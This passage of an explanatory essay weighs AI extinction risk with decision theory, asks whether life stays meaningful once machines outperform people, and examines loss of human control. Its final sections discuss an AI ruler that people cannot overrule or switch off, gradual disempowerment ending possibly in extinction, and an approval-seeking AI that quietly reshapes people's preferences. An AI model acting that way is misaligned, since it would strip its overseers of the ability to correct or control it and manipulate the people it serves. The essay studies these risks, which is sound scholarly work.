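The infinite totals lead to strange conclusions. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner refuses an AI that is certain to kill everyone in ten billion years, because a finite future is worse than the infinite one available without AI. Yet he can't say that building an AI with a 99% chance of causing extinction tomorrow is worse than not building it, because 1% of infinity is still infinity. By expected value alone, he can't even prefer a 1% risk to a 99% risk of the same catastrophe. He can solve that last problem by adding a rule that, between two gambles with the same outcomes, the one with the better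 chance of the good outcome is better. But the rule doesn't apply to the choice between building AI and not building it, because their outcomes differ.

One possible fix is to add up welfare only up to some date, and see which option stays ahead as that date moves later. This ranks the undefined cases, but it favours launching AI at any extinction risk below 100%. With 5% growth, a launch with a 99% risk of extinction has the higher expected total after about 600 years.

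A better response is to question the assumption of endless growth. At 20% a year, consumption would multiply by about 10⁸⁷ in a thousand years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth stopped after a century, the total would be finite and the break-even risk, at a 5% discount rate, would be about 90%. The infinity therefore comes from extending a formula too far, but removing it does not make the planner cautious. Caution requires a higher curvature, and Growiec and Prettner's preferred γ of 1.5 gives finite totals at every positive discount rate.

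Many philosophers reject any discounting of future welfare. Without discounting, even capped utility adds up to infinity if humanity might last forever. A small constant yearly risk of extinction would make the total finite, but someone who gives any probability to an endless good future still gets an infinite total. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Such a person can't derive a break-even risk below 100% for any gamble that might lead to the endless future.

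### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

People can agree on how good and how likely each outcome of a gamble is, yet disagree about whether to take it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve guarantees her 49 new species. Another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 to 49, but choosing the first seems perfectly sensible.

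The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this, called risk-weighted expected utility. A person starts with the worst outcome, which she is sure to do at least as well as. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her probability of getting at least that much. For three outcomes from worst to best, u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value of an option is

u₁ + r(probability of u₂ or better) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

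If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², an even chance gets a weight of only 1/4, and Sheila values the risky reserve at 25 species. She can now be cautious even if her utility function has low curvature, because r describes her attitude to risk and the utilities describe only how good the outcomes are.

Applied to AI, the value of building is d + r(1 − p)(u − d), so the break-even risk satisfies

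r(1 − p*) = (s − d)/(u − d)

With d = 0, s = 1 and u = 10, ordinary expected value gives a break-even risk of 90%. With r(q) = q², the chance of success must be at least the square root of 1/10, or about 32%, so the break-even risk falls to about 68%. In the two earlier cases where the break-even risk was 9%, it falls to about 5%.

This treats the present course as a sure thing. If it is instead an even gamble between 0 and 2, the average is still 1, but the cautious person values it at only 0.5, and her break-even risk for AI rises to 78%. Risk aversion is a reason to avoid AI only to the extent that life without AI is safer.

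The possibility of mass suffering has a larger effect. In the earlier example, a launch with an 85% chance of utopia and a 5% chance of mass suffering matched the present course if the suffering was worth −150. With r(q) = q², the 5% chance gets a weight of almost 10%, and the launch matches the present course if the suffering is worth only about −64.

But risk weighting does not prevent fanaticism. It turns a chance of 10⁻²⁸ into a weight of 10⁻⁵⁶, but if value has no upper limit, a large enough utopia still outweighs the alternatives.

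### Should cautious people prefer extinction?

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to the long-term future. He compares four possible futures, measuring each in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

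A donor can slightly lower the chance of extinction, slightly raise it or do nothing. If that chance changes, the probabilities of the other three outcomes change in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction has the highest ordinary expected value, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one.

Now let r(q) = q^1.5, which is less cautious than q². The weight on the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 7 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one. Anything that makes a long future more likely therefore makes the gamble worse, so the donor should try to hasten human extinction.

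Pettigrew does not tell people to do this. He leaves open whether they should instead reject the theory of value behind the example, which counts only pleasure and pain. The result holds even if the probability of extinction changes a lot. But at this level of caution, it reverses if art, knowledge and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if the donor's money also improves the futures in which humanity survives. For more cautious donors, it would take larger changes to reverse the result.

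Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that extinction is not the only alternative to misery. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to make a good or mediocre future more likely than to make extinction more likely. A cautious donor should therefore look first at preventing permanent tyranny or ending factory farming. People are also very unlikely to die out voluntarily, so an attempt to hasten extinction might involve wars or weapons that make a miserable future more likely. These replies defeat the practical advice, but they don't restore the case for preventing extinction at any cost. A cautious person still has a strong reason to care what kind of future she is preserving.

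Pettigrew's second argument is meant to persuade people who are not cautious themselves. He argues that when a decision might harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the cautious. For example, he thinks a mountain guide roped to seven other climbers should turn back if three of the eight would refuse the risk, even if the other five would go on. Most people are averse to risk, and most future people probably will be too.

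Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent would more naturally explain why turning back seems right, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. They also doubt that anyone can apply Pettigrew's rule to future people, since our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a couple's child would grow up cautious in a suburb and bold in a city, with an equally uncertain life in either. If we judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, the couple should pick the city even if life there is slightly worse, because a bold child would rate the same gamble more highly. That looks like a mistake, and the same reasoning could justify an AI launch by the attitudes it would produce in everyone.

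### When nobody knows the odds

Every example so far has assumed a known probability, but estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. The next table uses estimates that Growiec and Prettner took from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, plus a March 2026 forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus. It compares them with three break-even risks from Growiec and Prettner's model: the published figures for γ = 1.5 and γ = 1, and the figure for γ = 1.5 after the correction described earlier.

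| Source and estimated risk | Break-even 0.28% | Break-even 16% | Break-even 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher: below 0.01% | Build | Build | Build |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records): 0.38% | Hold off | Build | Build |
| Metaculus, AI's share of extinction risk by 2100: about 3% | Hold off | Build | Build |
| Elon Musk: 10–20% | Hold off | Either | Build |
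| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher: 20% | Hold off | Hold off | Build |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher: 50% | Hold off | Hold off | Hold off |

With a break-even risk of 16%, the verdict changes between the third row and the fifth, and Musk's own range includes both answers.

Another problem is that these forecasts measure the overall risk of doom, whereas the decision depends on the risk once AI takes over. A forecast of doom can be low because the forecaster expects AI to be safe, or because she doubts that anyone will build it. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the superforecasters' 0.38% with a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 10% chance of each kind of bad goal, which makes the risk of doom 19% given a takeover. Their illustration of Musk's view has a much higher chance of takeover but the same 19% risk once it happens. The numbers are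 invented, but they show that two people whose forecasts differ by a factor of 40 could agree about whether to take the gamble. If the break-even risk is 16%, both should refuse, because 19% exceeds it.

Expected value can handle disagreement among experts if we know how much to trust each one. Someone who trusts a 3% estimate and a 50% estimate equally can use their average, 26.5%. But she may have no good reason to trust them equally, or in any other exact proportion. In that case, some philosophers think she should have an imprecise probability, meaning a range instead of a single number.

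Suppose the risk ranges from 3% to 50%, with d = 0, s = 1 and u = 1.19, which gives a break-even risk of 16%. The expected value of building AI then ranges from about 0.6 to 1.15, compared with 1 for holding off. A person who judges each option by its worst expected value in the range holds off. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range, so she may do either. A stricter rule counts one option as better only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, so neither is better here. Imprecision makes no difference to the choice if the break-even risk lies outside the range. With u = 10, for example, the break-even risk is 90%, and all three rules favour building.

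In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing an action's consequences. In the first, we have no more reason to expect one outcome than its opposite. Helping a stranger across the road might change when her children are conceived, and so cause or prevent the birth of a tyrant, but we can let these two possibilities cancel. In the second, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. A pause in AI development is a good example. It could give safety researchers time, but Bostrom listed fourteen ways it might backfire, and nobody has a reliable way to add up these effects.

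In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen shows that if the long-run effects of our actions matter most and our probabilities for them are imprecise, the strict rule may not even rank a charity that prevents malaria above one that grants wishes to sick children. One reply is that the rule must be too strict. But if we settled the ranking by using a single precise probability, we would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

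Imprecision is especially damaging when the probabilities are tiny. In the example at the start of this section, a launch was worth making if its chance of success was above 10⁻²⁸, and no evidence could establish whether the true figure was 10⁻²⁵ or 10⁻³¹. Averaging the two doesn't help much. Someone who gave the higher figure a weight of only 1% would get an average of about 10⁻²⁷ and launch, so her decision would depend on the most optimistic estimate she took even slightly seriously.

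## Would life still be meaningful if machines did everything better?

Someone who knew the exact odds would still have to decide how good success would be. Great wealth and very long lives might be worth less than the models assume if nothing people did was useful. Discussions of this worry usually start with a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974.

### The experience machine

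Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experiences she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints the 1989 version, in which she must decide whether to plug in for the rest of her life. If she does, she won't remember plugging in.

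Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, and the machine would give us only the feeling of it. If he is right, hedonism is false, because it holds that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a person's life goes for her. A hedonist would have to rank a planet full of reliable experience machines as one of the best possible futures.

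Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, though their reasons are disputed. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original case to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case. He asked students to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them they were plugged into a simulation by mistake and have spent their whole life in it, and offers to disconnect them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three groups, each told something different about their real life outside the simulation.

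| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| No details | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered a great deal to people, far more than half should have chosen it when it came with a fortune. De Brigard concluded that the students were attached to whatever life they already had, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. It also affects more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap.

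De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. He never gave his students Nozick's original case for comparison. Someone who leaves the simulation also loses everyone she knows, which is a better reason to stay than inertia.

Weijers tried to measure status quo bias by changing Nozick's case in stages. Removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, raised the share who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the students would do themselves, added 12 points. Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12, bringing the share who recommended the machine to about 55%. Only the last change targeted only the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total shift.

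Relationships seem to matter at least as much. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that 42% of 140 American adults thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. The figure was 68% in a second group of 101, who read that their family and friends had all plugged into machines of their own. Weijers takes this to show that reality is not worth much without family. But it also suggests that people want their actual family, because the machine offered improved copies of them in both versions.

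The machine in most of these studies also offers a much more enjoyable life, so a person could value reality and still choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed that difference by telling 81 people that both lives would be equally happy. Seventy-three, or 90%, said a stranger should choose reality. Participants couldn't select "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice didn't matter.

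In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a milder offer, a pill that would give people the pleasant experiences without the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of their participants accepted the pill, while 29% accepted a place in the machine. Both Nozick and De Brigard can explain this result, because someone on the pill still sees the real world and deals with real people, and she also keeps most of her present life.

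Status quo bias therefore explains some of the refusals, but Rowland's result is hard to explain unless people also care about reality for its own sake. This is of limited help with AI, because Nozick wanted to isolate the value of reality and so told his readers to assume that nobody would need them outside the machine. In a fully automated world, people would live in reality but might never be needed. To judge that world, we have to know what makes an activity worth doing when we could get its result without doing it.

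### What a better machine takes away

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life is meaningful when a person is actively engaged in things that she loves and that are worth loving. Both parts are necessary. Someone who is bored by her valuable work doesn't get much meaning from it, and neither does someone happily devoted to a pet goldfish.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) concerns a narrower good. On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. The process is difficult if it demands intense effort, and it causes the product competently if the person understands what she is doing well enough that the result isn't luck. The product can be worthless in itself, as when someone climbs a mountain and comes down again, but a valuable product makes the achievement greater.

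A better machine affects these two goods differently. A doctor may love her work as much as ever after machines become better at it, but her patients would be worse off if she kept treating them, so on Wolf's account the activity has lost most of what made it worthwhile. Difficulty in Bradford's sense depends on how much effort a task takes the person doing it, and a better machine doesn't reduce that effort just by existing. A mathematician who works out a proof alone has done something just as hard even if a computer found the same proof years earlier. She would lose the achievement only if she let the computer do the hard part.

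The table applies both accounts to some activities that machines could do better or make unnecessary.

| Activity | Meaning (Wolf) | Achievement (Bradford) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating patients | Mostly lost | Lost if the machine makes the decisions |
| Proving a known theorem alone | Reduced, though understanding is still worthwhile | Kept |
| Climbing a mountain | Kept if climbing is worthwhile in itself | Kept |
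| Looking after an old friend | Kept if the friend wants her in particular | Kept where it is difficult |
| Listening to music | Kept | Little to lose |

Activities are therefore most at risk when their point is a result that other people need and don't care who provides.

### The achievement gap

Paid work is mostly of that kind. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement at work by the value of the output, how far the worker rather than luck produced it, how much effort or time she put in, and whether she did it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to weaken the first three even when nobody loses a job.

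The damage depends on how the work is divided. Some people will maintain the machines, and Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. Others will follow instructions generated by machines, like a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. People who supervise the machines keep more of the credit, but they are a minority, and even they may not understand how the result came about. The programmers of AlphaGo, the system that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in 2016, did not work out its winning moves.

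Lee retired three years later, saying that he could no longer be the best even if he became the world's number one. Beating other people at Go was as hard as before, so on Bradford's account his achievements were intact. But he had lost the purpose of being the best there is, which only one player can fulfil. Chess has remained popular for decades after a computer beat its world champion, probably because most players never had that purpose.

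Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could make up for lost achievement with more autonomy, training and companionship, but they doubt this would be enough, since good morale is little comfort to someone who staples paper all day. But many people did such work long before AI, and they would lose little achievement if a machine took it over.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher goes further and argues that we should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them, because they put workers under an employer's control, take up most of their time and increasingly fail to provide a secure income. He worries about automation in the rest of life. If machines also solve scientific and moral problems, people's actions will no longer make much difference to what happens. Machines may also distract people, steer their choices and run a world they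 can't understand, until they become passive recipients of what machines provide.

Danaher considers two responses. In the "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to stay useful. He thinks this might only prolong the competition that makes work so bad. He prefers the "virtual utopia", where people stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to activities with low stakes. It need not involve computer simulation. His main example is games, an idea he takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits.

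### A utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could easily carry it there. She accepts rules against doing so because they make golf possible.

Suits then imagined a society where machines meet every need and all knowledge is available. People there would have no practical reason to do anything, so he argued that whatever they still chose to do for its difficulty would be a game. Someone who built a house by hand would be playing a game, as a golfer does. He concluded that games are the ideal of human life because they are what we would do if we had nothing we needed to do.

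The book ends with a doubt, however. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. Rather than admit that nobody needs what they do, they begin to persuade themselves, falsely, that handmade houses are better than computer-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

### Bostrom's defence

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the extreme case in which superintelligence arrives safely, people share its benefits well, and human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental".

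Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Shallow redundancy means there are no jobs, and he thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it. Schools would prepare children for conversation, art, sport, games and the appreciation of nature instead of employment. Under deep redundancy, leisure activities lose their practical point too. There would be no practical need to exercise if tiny robots could condition your muscles while you sleep, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain. A robot might even be better than parents at bringing up their children.

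Bostrom answers by adding goods one at a time and seeing how attractive the result becomes. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about the book, he begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture drug addicts. He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning the pleasure comes from something worth attending to, such as beauty or an important truth. People could also do things worth doing for their own sake.

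He also adds artificial purpose. People can set themselves goals that limit the means, as golfers do, so that a machine's help would defeat the point. His last defence is what he calls sociocultural entanglement, where people's ties to one another create tasks that a machine can't take over. The Independent gives the example of a handmade gift that expresses your feelings for someone you care about. A machine could make a better object, but it wouldn't be a gift from you in the same way.

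The defence is more convincing against boredom than against pointlessness. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has altered his own mind to delight in carving table legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but his life still looks empty from outside. On Wolf's account, he loves carving table legs, but the activity isn't worthy of his love, and no change to his brain can make it so.

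Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes how Bostrom responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a deep utopia could not produce any value that machines wouldn't have produced anyway. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have more opportunity to do than they have now. He develops his own theory, in which meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. This purpose doesn't require her to produce anything good.

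Hammerton finds this theory plausible but notes that Bostrom never systematically defends it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, although his case for optimism partly depends on the gain being larger. Anyone who wanted to put a value on utopia would have to weigh the two, whatever theory of meaning they preferred.

### Can chosen difficulty replace real need?

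Danaher and Nyholm provide an objection to artificial purpose, which is that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. If someone types a letter with her toes when her hands work, the letter is no greater an achievement. In a world where machines can do everything, all human effort might seem just as needlessly difficult.

Suits's definition provides a reply. The typist wants to produce a letter, and typing with her toes is a bad way to do it, but the golfer wants to play golf, so using a club is no more arbitrary than having rules at all. In *Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about Everest. A climber could already hire a helicopter, but this doesn't spoil the climb, because everyone agrees that taking one would be cheating.

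So chosen difficulty can preserve effort, skill and the possibility of failure, but it is much less clear that it can make anyone useful. Alexander describes one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber someone to save. He finds this gimmicky, and most readers will agree. The sadness exists only to be relieved, and the two could cancel the arrangement whenever they liked.

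A need doesn't have to be unchosen to be real, though. People who decide to have a child create someone who needs them, and nobody calls that a gimmick. The difference seems to be that the child has her own interests, which her parents can't cancel. If she wants her parents at her bedside instead of a more skilful robot, they are useful to her in a way that no machine can be. Alexander's examples of similar ties include a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Such needs may well survive, but they depend on people continuing to prefer one another's company. A few acquaintances of the interviewer in the Clearer Thinking episode already prefer talking to a machine, which leaves their friends with one fewer need to meet.

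Alexander also doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. Suppose scientists could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in a year's time. A weightlifting contest would then reward whoever had the best genes and missed the fewest sessions. If people could also redesign their bodies, nobody could say what counted as an unfair advantage. Team games would be harder to predict. For people who want real danger, Bostrom briefly suggests areas where the technology doesn't work and a climber who falls into a crevasse will die. Alexander likes the idea but asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help. A rescue service would remove the danger, but refusing to rescue her would be cruel.

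Being needed, which these arguments treat as a good, usually depends on something bad. Doctors are needed because people are ill. Bostrom says in the interview that the world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia, and no one would keep the disease going to give doctors a purpose. When machines remove a serious need, the people who had it nearly always gain more than the people who used to meet it lose. The case against automation is strongest where the need is mild and meeting it is rewarding, as with cooking for friends or teaching a willing student. People could also most easily agree to keep doing things themselves in those cases.

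### What happens to people without work?

Some evidence comes from people who have already lost their jobs. The classic study, by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel (1933), describes Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families lost their work when the textile factory closed during the Depression. The villagers had much more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They were also very poor, so we can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

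*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some of them paid work, others the same amount of money without work, and the rest neither. Employment improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66% of the people with jobs were willing to go on working without pay. Unemployment was normal in the camps, so the benefit probably didn't come only from escaping the shame of being out of work. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, and it is harder to say whether they would have chosen to work unpaid if they had also had good schools, sports clubs and freedom to travel.

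*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired straight from a job showed little change. The paper's explanation is that society expects people of working age to work but doesn't expect it of retirees. If so, part of the misery of unemployment would disappear in a society where nobody was expected to have a job.

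Guaranteed income trials test whether people stop working once they can afford to work less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked between one and two hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and spent much of the extra time on leisure. This small drop is only weak evidence that people love their jobs, because $1,000 a month isn't enough to live on and the recipients knew the payments would stop.

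Research on AI at work is newer and mostly covers short tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran online experiments with more than 3,500 people, some of whom used a chatbot for tasks such as writing emails or thinking up ideas. The chatbot improved their work, but when they moved on to a different task without it, they reported less interest and more boredom than people who had worked alone throughout. That fits Danaher and Nyholm's worry about machines taking over the rewarding part of a job, although half an hour of boredom in an experiment is very different from a meaningless career.

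None of these studies covered a society without necessary work. The unemployed and the retired live among people who still have jobs, and depend on them for food, medicine and much of their idea of a respectable life. Retired people can also look back on decades of being useful, which someone born after the last job disappeared could not do. The villagers of Marienthal and the refugees in Bangladesh also hadn't attended schools that prepared them for leisure, like those Bostrom describes. Their experience suggests that free time alone doesn't produce a leisure culture, but we can't infer from it whether people raised in one would miss being needed.

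## Is it bad for people to lose control of their future even if they are well off?

People could fill their days with games, friendship and music and still have no say in what happens to their society. For example, an AI might govern the whole world well, making the laws, managing the economy, and preventing wars and most diseases. Everyone would be healthy and content. People would choose their own friends and hobbies, but they couldn't overrule the AI, replace it or switch it off.

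Most of the models described so far, including Growiec and Prettner's, would count this as a success because they assign no negative value to the handover itself. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe. They think it would waste an enormous amount of human potential even if living standards never fell below today's. The same world could therefore count as a utopia or a catastrophe, depending on the calculation.

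### What could be wrong with a kind ruler?

One practical worry is that nobody could correct the AI if its aims changed for the worse. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. If the chance of such a change were 0.1% each year, there would be only about a one in four chance that the AI would keep treating people well for 1,400 years, the remaining life expectancy in Bostrom's model. On this view, agency is valuable because it protects welfare, so the worry would disappear if the AI were guaranteed to treat people well forever.

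Agency may also be part of a good life in itself. If an adult's wise parents chose her career, her home and her husband, and chose better than she would have, many people would think she was missing something, even if she was happy. She might still achieve things by working hard and skilfully at the career they picked, so what she lacks is something other than achievement.

It is less obvious that this applies to whole societies. Few people feel their lives are worse because they have no influence over interest rates. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or even incomprehensible. But communities that gave individuals little choice have often fought hard against foreign rule, so they may have valued collective control more than individual control.

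The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different objection. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference. He calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power of interference that one doesn't control, and he defines freedom as its absence. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she wants, but the law of the time allows him to stop her, so she acts only with his permission.

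Pettit also points out that if freedom were only the absence of interference, people could make themselves freer by flattering whoever has power over them. That seems wrong, because someone who has to keep another person's favor is not free.

Interference doesn't always involve domination. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only with a day's notice. If you ask for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because you set the terms. Similarly, an AI could have a lot of authority without dominating anyone, provided people could really take that authority back.

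The three objections come apart when we change the details of the case.

| Version of the case | Is people's welfare at risk? | Do their lives lack agency? | Does the AI dominate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could change its aims | Yes | Yes, at least collectively | Yes |
| Its kindness can never fail | No | Yes, at least collectively | Yes, on Pettit's view |
| People can replace it but never want to | Much less | Only if they leave every big decision to it | No |
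| It lets towns govern themselves but can overrule them | Yes | Much less | Yes |

The second version is the hardest for Pettit. A human master's kindness can always fail, so our reaction to the kind slaveholder may partly be fear of what he might do next. Many religious people believe that a perfectly good God has unlimited power over them and don't feel wronged by it. Pettit could reply that Nora and Torvald ought to be equals, whatever Torvald's character, though it is unclear whether people have the same claim to equality with an AI. But nobody knows how to build an AI whose kindness can never fail, so the practical worry and the worry about domination both apply to any system people might actually launch.

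### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing power or disobeying orders. In their view, governments and markets serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than it seems, because we have never seen a society without it.

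In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have it because somebody needs their work. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, which limits how badly even a dictator can treat the population. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers also gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

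AI could remove these reasons one at a time. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and states that do so fall behind other states. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes them easier to replace. Eventually the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. Its automated police don't refuse orders, and its surveillance systems let it stop a protest before it grows. Citizens may still vote, but they have little left to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

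In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be very well off for a while. Their incomes could grow through investments or government payments, while crime and corruption fall. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to some Indigenous cultures of North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence in the states around them.

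This stage looks a lot like life under the kind ruler, but nothing keeps it stable. AI companies might outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford necessities, even in a very rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment and think it could end in extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only move the problem. Citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, so the state would have power over them instead of the other way round. If the state also protected people from manipulative AI-made media, it would gain control over what they see and hear.

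### Would people let it happen?

Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, which suggests that good institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. Norway still needs its workers, though, so it tests only part of the argument. Many countries also look after people who can't work, such as small children and severely disabled people. But those people usually have relatives whose work and votes matter, and in a fully automated economy nobody would have working relatives.

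Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse. People respond to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI could form mass movements or enter serious conflict long before the machines were ready. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

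This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but mainly to explain why it would stop working. Both arguments could be right about different periods. A general strike is powerful only while the economy needs workers, so Jedlička's argument suggests people have a better chance of stopping the process early than of reversing it later. Early resistance also has a downside if rival countries carry on. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the decline.

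The gradual version also fits Pettit's theory less well. He thinks only agents, whether individuals or organised groups, can dominate people. When people lose influence slowly across thousands of companies and ministries, there is no single ruler, and they might lose all of it without anyone having taken it from them.

### An AI that does exactly what people want

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI could leave people with less control over their lives even if it faithfully carries out their intentions.

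One argument starts from the fact that people's intentions come partly from the world around them, which now includes AI. An AI that aims for human approval can succeed by giving people what they already want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. For hard problems, changing what people want may be much easier than providing it. The AI could do this without lying or seeking power, just by keeping whatever methods earned approval.

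People might not notice that they had lost control, because feeling in control is different from being in control. On one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares it with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of control. You can tell from this feeling that you moved your own arm, but not where the wish to move it came from.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of simulations. In the first, a person chooses at random among four options that pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is worth one point on average, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. An AI that learns by watching 10,000 choices still rates the 10-point option best 31% of the time and the 100-point option best only 18% of the time, because luck affects its running estimates differently.

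The next simulation leaves out the AI and lets the person's values drift at random. She keeps choosing among all four options. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and slightly raises the value she places on it. Each increase is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but she ends up choosing one option almost every time.

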